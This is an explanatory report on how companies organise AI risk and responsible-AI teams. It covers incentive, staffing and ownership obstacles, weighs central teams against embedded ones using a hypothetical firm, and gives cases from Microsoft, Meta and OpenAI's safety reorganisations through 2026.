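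The assessors could judge the risk team's power with little technical information. They would need the date and content of each recommendation against a launch, the leadership's decision, and any change to the model or safeguards in between. From these they could count how often the leadership overruled the team and how often a product head gave way before the dispute reached the leadership. They would also need a list of all models in use, including small trials, to find any that nobody had submitted for review.

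## What obstacles do these teams meet inside large firms?

A central AI risk team can have the formal right to stop a launch but seldom use it, because it hears about the product too late or has nobody free to test it. Most of what outsiders know about these obstacles comes from researchers who interviewed the staff. Deng and colleagues searched academic databases for peer-reviewed studies that asked people in industry about responsible AI work, then followed citations until they found nothing new. They collected 161 studies dating from 2019 to August 2025. Two of them took notes on each study's methods, results and recommendations, and the group sorted the notes into themes.

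The work has become more professional, with specialised jobs and regular procedures replacing earlier improvisation. Recent studies also describe steering committees and mandatory internal rules, and for some staff good documentation counts towards their performance targets.

More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than building and releasing AI. Teams are severely understaffed, and they particularly lack designers, user researchers and policy specialists. Companies tend to assign engineers to model development first. People who test for bias or privacy problems often have to work within a product team's timetable and budget, so their tests are less thorough than they could be. Studies from 2024 and 2025 report more dedicated jobs, but staff still see themselves as far outnumbered by core developers. Many take on work outside their formal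 roles to compensate, and burn out.

The evidence has gaps beyond its reliance on interviews. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. Most participants worked in the US, the UK or the rest of Europe, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Executives, lawyers and compliance officers rarely appear, so the views of the people who set the budgets are mostly missing. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, and research on the leading AI laboratories is scarce. The studies also cover responsible AI staff of every kind, including some who work inside a single product team. The figure of 120 shows how often researchers heard a complaint, not how many companies have the problem. All nine reviewers had published studies of this type, and five work at Microsoft.

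### Launch deadlines and promotion rules

Suppose Halvern reviews its staff every December, and the homework tutor's product manager needs a successful launch to be promoted. A three-week delay in June would make little difference, but the same delay in early December would push the launch into the next review and might postpone the promotion by a year. The manager could therefore care a great deal about children's safety and still hope that the central team finds nothing in December.

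*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) described the difficulty of getting a measure of ethics into annual personnel reviews, at a time when company-wide AI risk teams were rare. The study drew on fieldwork and on interviews with 17 people, most of whom had some formal responsibility for ethics at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Someone raised this difficulty at nearly every meeting of ethics staff that the researchers attended. One interviewee said that companies rewarded employees for revenue, launches and clicks, regardless of the company's motto.

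For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology and consulting firms. Ethics staff met little open hostility. Product teams usually agreed that the work mattered but said they had no time for it before the launch. Product managers controlled the schedule and much of the money, so ethics staff sometimes had to ask them to pay for a new dataset out of the product's budget. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch.

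Product managers give a similar account. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 in the US and surveyed 303 people in product jobs, mostly in the US, the UK and Canada. One manager said promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly.

Practitioners most often ask for senior leaders to include responsible AI in employees' performance goals. One of Ali's interviewees had been advised to get the chief executive to adopt fairness as a "North Star" metric, one of the few that a whole company tries to improve. The survey gives some support for this approach, since people who reported clear incentives were more likely to have run audits, bias tests or simulated attacks, all of which need other people's time. Incentives had no reliable link with protecting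 private data, which a manager can do alone.

Halvern could also soften the December deadline by counting a launch as on time in the manager's review if the central team confirmed that it was delayed for a safety reason. Without that confirmation, a manager whose product was late for other reasons would be tempted to claim a safety problem.

### Harms that are hard to measure

Companies can usually measure how much a safeguard reduces use more easily than how much harm it prevents. Suppose the tutor's team tests a reminder that tells children to take a break, showing it to 10,000 children but not to another 10,000. Within a week the team can see that the reminder reduces use by 5%. Suppose one child in 1,000 would come to depend on the tutor over a year, and the reminder halves this number. After a year the team would expect ten cases without the reminder and five with it. But even if the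 reminder had no effect, 15 cases would split at least this unevenly about 30% of the time. So although the reminder works, the product manager would have much stronger evidence that it reduces use than that it prevents dependence.

Ali and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student who had interned at a large technology company that earned money from users' engagement. The student's team had to prove that the company would lose more by leaving a feature alone than by restricting it, and the student never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. The company kept the feature as it was by default, so the people who wanted a change had the whole burden of proof.

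For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Most of the interviewees had trouble showing what their work achieved. Product teams worked to short deadlines and preferred goals they could measure quickly, while engineering teams often lacked the skills for qualitative research. Some interviewees thought misleading metrics were more dangerous than having none.

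Later research supports that concern. According to Deng and colleagues, Balayn and other researchers reported in 2023 that many developers ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the metrics they had picked to argue that their model was fair. Engineers also like to have a passing score. When one of Ali's interviewees recommended a fairness toolkit, engineers asked whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%, but often no law or agreed standard set a threshold.

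Staff who can't produce a convincing number use other arguments. Deng and colleagues found four that recur across the studies: the work will take little effort, it protects profit and reputation in the long run, customers are asking for it, and the law requires it or soon will. Some staff avoid the word "ethics" and offer to help improve the product. In interviews and workshops for *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023), practitioners described "piggybacking" on projects and slogans that their companies already supported. At Halvern, the central team might add a test for unfair treatment of women to an existing project to improve the job-ranking program's accuracy.

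These tactics can get work started, but the work then depends on other priorities. The test for unfair treatment, for example, might end when the accuracy project does. Researchers also warn that a company persuaded by arguments about its reputation may do only the visible part of the work. Legal duties give the work a firmer basis, especially in companies whose legal departments already have money and influence.

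### Small staffs

Halvern's central team of fifteen has limited time to examine each product release. If each person works 1,600 hours a year and spends half of that on rules, reports and incidents, the team has 12,000 hours left for examining products. Twelve products that each release a new version every month produce 144 releases a year, which leaves about 83 hours for each. If the product teams switch to weekly releases, the same staff have about 19 hours for each.

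Ali and colleagues interviewed one director at a large technology company for an outsider's view. The director had never consulted the company's fairness team, and said, reasonably, that small teams could not "keep on auditing the entirety of products". The director added that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But outside academics had repeatedly criticised that part of the business for racial bias in its algorithms.

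In 2019, 14 of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed worked only on responsible AI, while 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had looked for bias in models that were about to go into use. The volunteers often could not get credit for this work in their performance reviews. Dedicated jobs have since become more common, but Deng and colleagues note that they are often insecure.

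The work needs skills that few people have, so adding staff would not solve the problem by itself. More than 120 of the reviewed studies found that even people assigned to responsible AI did not have enough expertise or training. Many learn on the job from mentors and colleagues in other teams, so researchers advise companies to give people time to learn this way. Mentoring slows a small team at first, because its most experienced members have to do the teaching.

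Good tools can save time if product teams use them. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* reports that teams were more likely to use tools that were part of the software in which they already built or monitored models. Halvern's central team could add its drug-dose questions to the system engineers use to release new versions, so that the test runs without anyone requesting it. The team could then spend its time on failures and unusual products.

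Product teams can also overload a small staff. Ali's interviewees described product staff who saw ethics as somebody else's problem and tried to hand over all the ethics work, including tasks that required knowledge of a model that only the product team understood.

### Late and partial information

While the tutor's memory feature is still being planned, deciding to delete each child's records at the end of term takes one meeting. Two weeks before launch, the same decision means changing the database, repeating the tests and rewriting the notice to parents. The central team's advice is just as good then, but the product team has much more reason to resent it.

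Ali and colleagues heard that product teams often asked for advice after training a model and shortly before releasing it. Staff who joined at the design stage reported much better experiences because their suggestions could shape the product. One interviewee thought early contact would remove most of the anger about delays, and asked why teams still came to ethics review so late. The promotion rules may be one reason, since a manager who expects the review to cause trouble has little incentive to bring it forward. The usual recommendation is to make an early review compulsory.

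Partial information can mislead a team even when it arrives in time. Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, interviewed 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organisations. In ordinary software work, specialists save time by hiding details from one another. For example, a designer hands over a finished specification, and the engineers don't explain their code. This works badly for AI, where the choice of training data or the pattern of a model's mistakes can change what users experience. Successful teams shared rough, low-level details that would normally be hidden.

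The study did not cover central risk teams, but they probably have a worse version of the same problem because they are further from the work. If the tutor's team reports that the product passed 96% of its safety tests, the central team cannot tell from the score alone whether the failures were clumsy refusals or advice on self-injury, so it should also ask for the failed conversations.

Shared models create another gap in what teams know. Deng and colleagues cite research on AI supply chains in which model developers could not see how people used the finished products, and product developers knew little about the choices behind the model. At Halvern, the research division might reduce the model's refusals because testers found them annoying, without knowing that the symptom checker relied on some of them. A central team that talks to both groups can pass this information on if someone tells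 it about the change.

Teams lose knowledge and contacts when a company reorganises. One of Ali's interviewees had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out which projects the company had already tried. Ethics staff also lost contacts they had spent months building and relied on because they had little formal authority. Written records help preserve knowledge. In some companies, staff now keep databases of model failures and users' complaints, which new employees can search after the people who handled a case have moved on.

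### Local readings of central rules

Suppose Halvern requires a person to review every important decision that its AI makes. The health unit takes this to mean that a doctor must read each dictated note before signing it. The unit that sells the job-ranking program considers it a review when a recruiter glances at the list and invites the top ten applicants. Both units truthfully report that they follow the rule.

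*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* gives the most detailed account of this problem. Over a year from June 2024, researchers from Stanford University and the luxury goods group LVMH assessed an unnamed multinational with more than 50 business units in retail, hospitality and other industries. They interviewed staff at headquarters and in the units, collected written answers and read internal documents. They focused on algorithms that were risky or often used, such as those that recommend products or forecast sales.

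The company had a charter of principles that formally applied to every unit, but it was still developing a way to check compliance. Some units tested their models for fairness, while others measured only performance. Technical staff had testing tools but often could not tell which measures mattered for their product. The charter's influence in a unit depended largely on personal relationships and on whether the unit had an enthusiast. Some of the variation was reasonable, because countries have different rules on consent and some uses are more sensitive than others, but headquarters could not easily distinguish sensible adaptation from neglect.

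The researchers propose three layers. Headquarters would set a short list of minimum practices for every unit, including standard documents and a way to identify high-risk uses. A central group would supply tools, training and advice. The units would apply these to their own products and report incidents. The researchers also propose that headquarters focus more on knowing where units use AI than on controlling how they use it.

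Nobody has yet shown that this proposal works better than the alternatives. The researchers had no access to code or data, so they could not check whether units with better procedures had safer systems. The company's own staff chose which algorithms to assess. The preference for knowledge over control also suits some companies more than others. A poor sales forecast in one shop chain does little damage elsewhere, but a fault in Halvern's shared model can reach all twelve products. Halvern would therefore need a longer list of minimum practices for the model than for what each unit builds on it.

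Clearer wording would also help. Halvern could state in its rule on human review that the reviewer must see the evidence behind a decision, have time to read it and sometimes reach a different conclusion. The last condition is easy to check, because a recruiter who has accepted 2,000 rankings in a row is probably not reviewing them.

### Unclear ownership

Before Halvern releases its note-taking tool, the security department checks who can open the notes, and the legal department checks the customer contract. The product manager sees both approvals and assumes that someone has also tested whether the tool assigns tasks to the right speaker, but nobody has. Each department has done its job properly, and the approvals make the missing test harder to notice.

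Smith and colleagues found that some product managers assume others have already done the checking, particularly at larger companies with many specialised teams. One said of a tool, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Other research had portrayed product managers as gatekeepers because engineers and ethics staff see them as the decision-makers, but the managers saw themselves as upholding standards that more senior people had set. An engineer may therefore stay silent, expecting the manager to decide, and the manager may go ahead, believing that a colleague or someone more senior has already checked.

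A central AI risk function can make this worse, because product staff may defer to it even when it has never seen their product.

In the early years, companies had trouble deciding who should own the work. When interviewees in Rakova's study raised possible harms, one obstacle was the question "Whose job is this?" Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics overlapped with legal work, content moderation, public policy, research and product design, so ethics staff tended to take whatever nobody else was doing. Formal roles have since partly settled who owns the work. But the decentralised multinational often still had no single route for escalating a high-risk project, and its units could deal with an incident without telling the rest of the company.

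The best-supported remedy is to write down who does what. In that multinational, units seemed to apply the rules more consistently where someone had explicitly assigned responsibility for documents, reviews and monitoring. Keeping records also helps. A manager in Smith's study described a tool in which staff register the data behind a product, including its licences and how the company collected it. Once someone approves the entry, its number goes into the product's record. If a manager at Halvern had to enter a number for the speaker test, they would discover that the test did not exist.

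Product staff also need to know what the company expects. In the survey, 77% said that they or their team lacked clarity about what responsible use meant. This figure is rough, since at least 4% of respondents must have ticked both this answer and "none". People who reported committed leaders had between 1.9 and 4.4 times the odds of following each of eight responsible practices. The increase in likelihood is smaller. If 10% of people without committed leaders ran audits, four times the odds would mean that about 31% of people with committed leaders did. People whose company had a generative AI policy had 14 times the odds of testing a system by attacking it, but this estimate is probably imprecise because only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done such testing.

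The survey can't show that leaders or policies caused the difference. A company might have committed leaders, written policies and good testing because it has plenty of money and experienced staff. Respondents described their own behaviour, and only about half of them were product managers in the strict sense. Google paid for the research, and a large technology company circulated the first invitation to the interviews, with a promise that the company would not see the data.

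### The cost of objecting

A good warning often looks like a mistake afterwards. Suppose a risk specialist at Halvern correctly estimates that a launch has a 10% chance of causing serious harm. If the company goes ahead, there is a 90% chance that no serious harm will follow and colleagues will remember the warning as a false alarm. If the company waits and fixes the problem, colleagues will see the delay but not the harm that the warning prevented.

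Staff feel that raising concerns is risky. One of Ali's interviewees said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was dangerous because objecting was not a normal part of the process. Another started a company's AI ethics work but left it after realising that anyone who found a serious problem near a launch would in effect have to become a whistleblower, without protection. The people who had to report such problems were often too junior to decide what to do about them. Interviewees thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

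The difficulty of getting interviews gives some idea of the pressure on these teams. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and four of those who agreed would not let the researchers record them. In Rakova's study, a few interviewees described stress, and some had left their organisations within a year of the interview. They may have left for other reasons, and neither study had a comparison group of other technology workers. The refusals could also bias the evidence in either direction, because the most frightened employees may have stayed silent and contented ones may have seen no reason to talk.

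By 2026 more of these workers had official roles, so raising concerns was more often part of their job. This made it somewhat less risky, but an official role does not protect someone whose job the company can easily cut. Deng and colleagues found that researchers still recommend outside channels for employees whose internal complaints bring no result, but do not agree on who should run those channels.

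Leaders can reduce the risk by asking for objections. A product manager in Smith's study said that clear expectations from leaders free everyone else to raise concerns. At a conference workshop that Rakova and colleagues held, several groups went further and proposed letting people at many levels veto an AI system, with legal protection for whistleblowers. The groups did not have to apply this proposal in a company, where a veto held by so many people would stop some good products.

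Halvern could take the more modest step of making objections routine. Before each launch, the central team would ask every reviewer to write down the most serious remaining problem and its estimated probability. An engineer who gives 10% would then be answering the same question as everyone else. After two years, the company could check whether about one in ten of the problems given a 10% estimate had occurred in products it launched unchanged. This would test the engineer's judgement more fairly than one launch that went well.

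### What product teams complain about

Product teams have good reasons for some of their resistance. Waiting weeks for a review costs them money even if it ends in approval. One manager in Smith's study worried about AI products going out without proper records, but also said that stopping people from shipping and then not telling them how to proceed would be a disaster for the company. Central reviewers may think their work is done once they refuse a product, but the refusal leaves the product team with a new problem to solve.

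A senior research leader similarly warned Metcalf and colleagues that staff who see a procedure as a "massive roadblock that adds no value" will not follow it unless they have to. A central team can make the procedure compulsory, but people who think it pointless will then do the minimum. Deng and colleagues found that many practitioners feared their own work was turning into this kind of box-ticking.

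Rules are often too general to be useful, a complaint found in more than 100 of the reviewed studies, from the earliest to the most recent. One of the few surveys of executives, Bughin's 2024 study of more than 1,000 in the US and Europe, found that companies struggled to apply the guidelines that large technology firms publish, largely because the guidelines did not match the stages of developing an AI system. Many testing tools have a related weakness because they were designed for systems that sort people into categories, such as good and bad credit risks. They are little help in judging whether a chatbot manipulates a lonely user.

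A general rule can make a product less safe. If Halvern's central team required a warning before all medical information, the doctors' dictation tool might show the same message forty times a day. Doctors would learn to dismiss it without reading it, and would then also dismiss a warning about a mistake in a dose.

Deng and colleagues report that people with backgrounds in law, ethics or design often struggle to turn a policy into instructions that engineers can use. Engineers, in turn, have difficulty explaining test results to managers and compliance staff. People who can translate between the groups are valuable, but the 2023 study of work on AI fairness found that companies gave this "bridging" work too little recognition. It would also tend to go unrewarded where promotion depends on launching products.

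Product teams are sometimes wrong about how safety work will affect their products. Some assumed that a fairness fix would make their models less accurate or reduce revenue. One of Ali's interviewees, who worked in trust and safety, often heard this concern but had not seen it happen. This is only one person's experience, and a fix that blocks some of a product's uses will annoy some customers. A small trial can settle many of these disagreements faster than an argument between two departments.

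The most promising way to improve the rules is to write them with the people who will use them. Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed a tool for a particular kind of product, industry or stage of development. In one, Wang and colleagues worked with ten AI practitioners on Farsight, which helps developers identify possible harms while building a prototype. Bogucka and colleagues designed an impact assessment form with developers and compliance specialists, who said it fitted both the EU's AI Act and their normal work. Their approval shows that people will probably fill in the form, but it doesn't show that the resulting products are safer.

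Halvern's central team could also change how it refuses. It could promise an answer by a fixed date, ask someone from the product team to check its understanding of the product, and include in every refusal at least one change that would lead to approval. The tutor's manager would then learn in the first week that the memory feature can launch if it deletes each child's records at the end of term.

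## Should the team be separate, or should the work be built into product teams?

If Halvern's fifteen risk specialists worked inside the product teams, their advice would come earlier and their rules would fit the products better. But they would depend on product heads for their budgets and promotions, which would make it harder for them to object to a launch. Companies have tried both arrangements, and some have switched from one to the other within a few years.

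### The case for building the work in

When risk work is built into a product team, the person reviewing a homework tutor's memory feature may have helped build it, and so knows which records it keeps and which parts of the code the engineers wrote in a hurry. A reviewer from another department has to ask, and can only ask about problems they already suspect. The reviewer on the product team also hears about a design early, when changing it takes only one meeting.

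Frequent releases strengthen this argument. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, explained the move in a memo seen by WIRED reporter Zeff. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Suppose Halvern's central team needs ten working days to test a version of the shared model, and the research division produces a new version every five. If the team tests one version at a time, it will miss every other version, while researchers who build the tests into training can cover them all.

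Building the work in also makes it harder to leave safety to someone else. The tutor's manager can't assume that another department has checked whether children come to depend on the product if no such department exists. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* (RAI means responsible AI) quotes Simon Chesterman, a professor at the National University of Singapore, who thinks true responsibility is possible only if the people deploying AI ensure human control and transparency.

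Specialists who work inside a product team can gain influence beyond their formal authority. An engineer will probably listen to doubts from a colleague who has repeatedly helped them with difficult bugs.

### The case for a separate team

A specialist who works for the head of the consumer unit has to tell the person who decides their pay, before the start of term, that the tutor isn't ready. Even a brave specialist will save objections for the worst cases, and may stop noticing the others. A member of a separate team can still be promoted after losing the argument, because the head of the consumer unit doesn't make that decision.

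Separate teams can also track all the company's risks together. Twelve specialists, each in a different product team, would probably miss both the common cause of the drug-dose fault and the research division's use of an unreleased model.

A separate team also protects the budget for safety work. A product head who is short of engineers two weeks before a launch can take them off safety testing, but can't take them from another department. This protection works only if someone more senior maintains it. When OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to work on controlling future AI systems, it publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team. Lawfare called this "not a trivial commitment" for a company whose main expense is computing power. OpenAI closed the team within a year, and Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote on leaving that it had sometimes struggled to get computing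 power.

Safety spending may last longer when it is part of a procedure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI models while they use tools in training and tests. The system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run those models. The two figures measure different things, but the monitoring budget grows automatically with the work, and nobody has to defend it every year. A company can therefore protect safety spending without a separate team, as long as somebody has the authority to stop researchers from switching the monitor off.

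### Which faults get fixed

The two arrangements probably get different faults fixed. Suppose Halvern's products develop 100 serious faults in a year, of which 80 are easy to fix and 20 would delay a launch. Specialists inside the product teams find 80% of each kind. A separate team sees less, so it finds 50%. Both groups fix all the easy faults they find. When a fix would delay a launch, the specialists inside the product teams get it made a quarter of the time, and the separate team 80% of the time.

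| Arrangement | Easy faults fixed | Launch-delaying faults fixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into product teams | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Separate team | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Central team with embedded staff | 64 | 13 | 77 |

The percentages are invented, but they show why people with experience of both arrangements can disagree. Building the work into product teams fixes 20 more faults in total, but the separate team fixes twice as many of the faults that somebody would rather leave alone. If each of those causes more than six times as much harm as an easy one, the separate team does more good overall, which a company would miss if it only counted fixes.

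The last row combines the product specialists' knowledge with the separate team's success in arguments. Its figures hold only if embedded staff pass on every costly fault they find. If they pass on only half, Halvern fixes six of these faults instead of 13, and the total falls to 70, barely more than with no central team.

### A central team with embedded staff

One compromise is to place specialists from the central team in product teams. The central team hires the specialists, pays them and decides on their promotion, but each sits with a product team, goes to its planning meetings and helps with its fixes. Specialists can take a case to the central team without the product head's permission. The central team keeps the company-wide records, tests the shared model and compares what its specialists report.

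Champions, such as those at Microsoft, are a cheaper way to build the work into product teams. Elizabeth Anne Watkins, a research scientist at Intel Labs, told MIT Sloan Management Review that an Intel council reviews AI projects throughout their life, and that a network of champions in the business units is a helpful addition to such a central team. But champions who still work for the product unit find it as hard as any other employee to report bad news about their own manager's launch.

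Embedding specialists also leaves fewer people in the central team. If Halvern places six of its fifteen specialists in product teams, the other nine have 14,400 working hours a year. Work on rules, reports and incidents already takes 12,000 of those hours, which leaves 2,400 for testing the shared model and for the six products without a specialist. Halvern could embed people only where mistakes do the most damage, such as in the symptom checker and the job-ranking program, but the photo editor's team would then have to rely on written rules alone.

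Specialists may also come to see the product as their colleagues do. Halvern could move each of them to another product every 18 months. The product team would lose some knowledge with each move, but a month's overlap between the old specialist and the new one would preserve part of it.

The compromise was popular with a panel of 12 experts. MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG asked them whether companies should centralise the management of responsible AI in a specific function rather than spread it across functions and business units. Half agreed or strongly agreed. According to the article, 11 of the 12 indicated in their comments that management should be both centralised and decentralised. The note to its chart makes the weaker claim that 92% (also 11 of 12) mentioned centralised management.

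The experts' comments suggest that they disagreed less than their votes imply. David Hardoon, who led data and AI at Union Bank of the Philippines, strongly agreed with centralising but thought each function should apply the rules itself. Paula Goldman of Salesforce neither agreed nor disagreed, and described much the same arrangement, in which engineering, security, product and legal staff handle different parts of the work and an oversight function looks at the whole. Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership strongly disagreed, arguing that putting every project through the same checks becomes a disadvantage when a project is complex.

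Twelve people are a small sample, and at least two of them led responsible AI work at their companies. Their answers show what experienced people recommend, which may not be what reduces harm. Most of them didn't say who should decide when the central team and a product head disagree. MIT Sloan Management Review's recommendations warn that a central team without clear decision rights will have responsibility but no authority. They also warn that a team covering every use of AI can become a bottleneck, while one covering only recognised AI projects will miss risks elsewhere.

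### Microsoft and Meta

In March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, which helped designers and engineers turn the company's AI principles into product features. According to press reports at the time, the team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI.

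This case doesn't clearly support either side. The team that Microsoft cut was separate, but it did the kind of work that supporters of building the work into product teams value most, joining those teams early and helping them with designs. The central office survived, perhaps because a company can't easily do without the people who write its rules and answer regulators. It has since taken on far more cases, but that doesn't show whether designers still get the help they used to.

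Meta came closer to building the work into product teams. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and, according to press reports, moved most of the members to the group developing generative AI products and others to the AI infrastructure group. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI.

NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the product risk assessments for its apps. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before launch. In the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex problems. In October 2025, according to press reports, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation as automated checks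 replaced manual reviews.

The questionnaire gives product teams more responsibility without giving them a specialist's knowledge. Whether automating 90% of reviews is too much depends on which cases the software handles without human review. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes carry a serious risk, and the software sends 100 changes to human reviewers. If those 100 include all 50 serious cases, automation has spared the reviewers 900 routine cases without reducing safety. If the software misses one serious case in ten, five dangerous changes go ahead without review by anyone outside the product team. Meta would need to check a random sample of the automated decisions to know which of these is closer to the truth.

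### OpenAI from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work more often than any other company described here.

| Date | Change | Where the staff or the work went |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI closes Superalignment | Other research teams |
| October 2024 | OpenAI closes AGI Readiness | Economic research to the chief economist; other destinations not given |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI closes Mission Alignment | Seven employees to other teams |
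| July 2026 | OpenAI puts its safety teams under a research executive | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI disbands Preparedness, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies this | Senior staff for each subject, who report to Saachi Jain |

OpenAI's Superalignment team had under four years to work out how to make superintelligent systems safe, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI moved the remaining members into its wider research and, less than ten days later, announced the board's Safety and Security Committee. Lawfare took the closure as a sign that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The team may also have closed because it depended too much on its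 two leaders. Either way, its researchers lost their own team and budget.

That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on preparedness and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) were "being increasingly marginalized". In October OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, and the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage said the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, would take over part of the team's work, but did not say where the rest of the staff would go (Fortune, 2024).

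Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes Mission Alignment, which OpenAI set up in September 2024, as a team to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own description of the team, which is about making AI systems safe and trustworthy. Disbanding the team matters much more if the second description is right. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and left the company in July 2026.

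None of these three teams mainly did launch reviews, so their closure is weak evidence about whether separate reviewers are better. It is more relevant to long-term work, because Superalignment studied systems that did not exist yet, and a product team with a release next month has little reason to take that over.

The merger of July 2026 affected launches more directly. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Jain took over on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Heidecke's work had included tests for dangerous capabilities. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. A month later, Google instead moved its responsibility team away from the researchers who build its models.

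### What is agreed about Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team is the best test of the argument, because it assessed catastrophic risks across subjects. In December 2025 OpenAI was looking for one person to lead it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the new head would be part of the Safety Systems organisation and work with the research, policy and product teams. The job included working out how a model might cause severe harm, running the tests and setting the thresholds.

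Eight months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denied. Constantin points out that the two accounts overlap, because both describe senior people who each look after one subject.

It also seems undisputed that the team lost its leader. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) states that Dylan Scandinaro no longer holds the post, and that this is the only change to the team. Engadget gives no source for that. OpenAI's public reply named Jain but no new head of preparedness.

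The dispute is therefore about whether a team still exists. Accounts of job losses differ too: Engadget's article mentions staff cuts, while Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Both rely on the Financial Times for the original story, as does CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, so the three articles are not independent sources. CTech also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the change by saying it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

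Brockman gives a good reason to move the cybersecurity specialists closer to the people who train models, since they can then test a model as it develops. But his reason is less convincing for having no head of preparedness. The leaders for biology and cybersecurity could each work inside a research group while one person with no other job compared their findings. If nobody at OpenAI now compares those findings, the company no longer does what the team was set up to do.

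Information made public since August has not settled the matter. In September the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and has worked on testing advanced models for the US government. The committee covers the whole company, so it could ask who now combines the separate findings.

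David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches and thought that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarises his argument, made in an essay in The Atlantic, that OpenAI's practice of looking for problems and then improving its safeguards guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures.

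Robinson's criticism applies to both arrangements. If a company expects to correct mistakes after release, safety staff inside product teams will spend their time on corrections, and a separate team will have trouble justifying a delay. Robinson knew the launches well, but he was describing the company's culture in general, and the quoted parts of his essay do not blame the July reorganisation.

### What would show that a reorganisation weakened the work

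A new organisation chart shows only who reports to whom, so finding out whether the work has suffered requires comparing the team's staff, access, tests and effect on launches before and after the change.

A team can lose much of its experience without getting smaller. Suppose Halvern's fifteen specialists have an average of four years in the job, and the five most experienced have eight years each. If newcomers replace those five, the average falls to 16 months. OpenAI has lost several experienced leaders. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and the former safety leader Sandhini Agarwal. Robinson wrote that three and a half years made him one of the company's longest-serving employees. Rapid hiring would also lower average service, so the useful figure is how many safety specialists left in the year before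 the merger and how many in the year after.

The reasons for those departures are also unclear. Specialists might leave because a reorganisation took away their influence, or because they had lost it long before. One person told Axios that OpenAI was finally clearing out executives who had performed badly, but the remark also covered the heads of sales and operations.

Access includes computing power as well as models and meetings. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped much of the work on its Astra models until it could move that work to more secure systems, and it prioritised safety and alignment research in the move. This is modest evidence that safety researchers still had a claim on scarce resources. The evidence would be stronger if they got the same priority when a product launch required the same computers.

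The number of completed tests can rise even as each release is tested less thoroughly. Suppose Halvern plans ten safety tests for each version of its shared model. Before a reorganisation, it releases 12 versions a year and completes nine tests on each, or 108 in all. Afterwards, it releases 24 versions a year and completes six tests on each, or 144 in all. Halvern could truthfully tell its board that it was completing a third more tests, although the share of planned tests completed had fallen from 90% to 60%. OpenAI's releases were speeding up before the merger, so its total number of tests would be a poor measure. Outsiders would need to know which planned tests it dropped and whether it shortened the plan.

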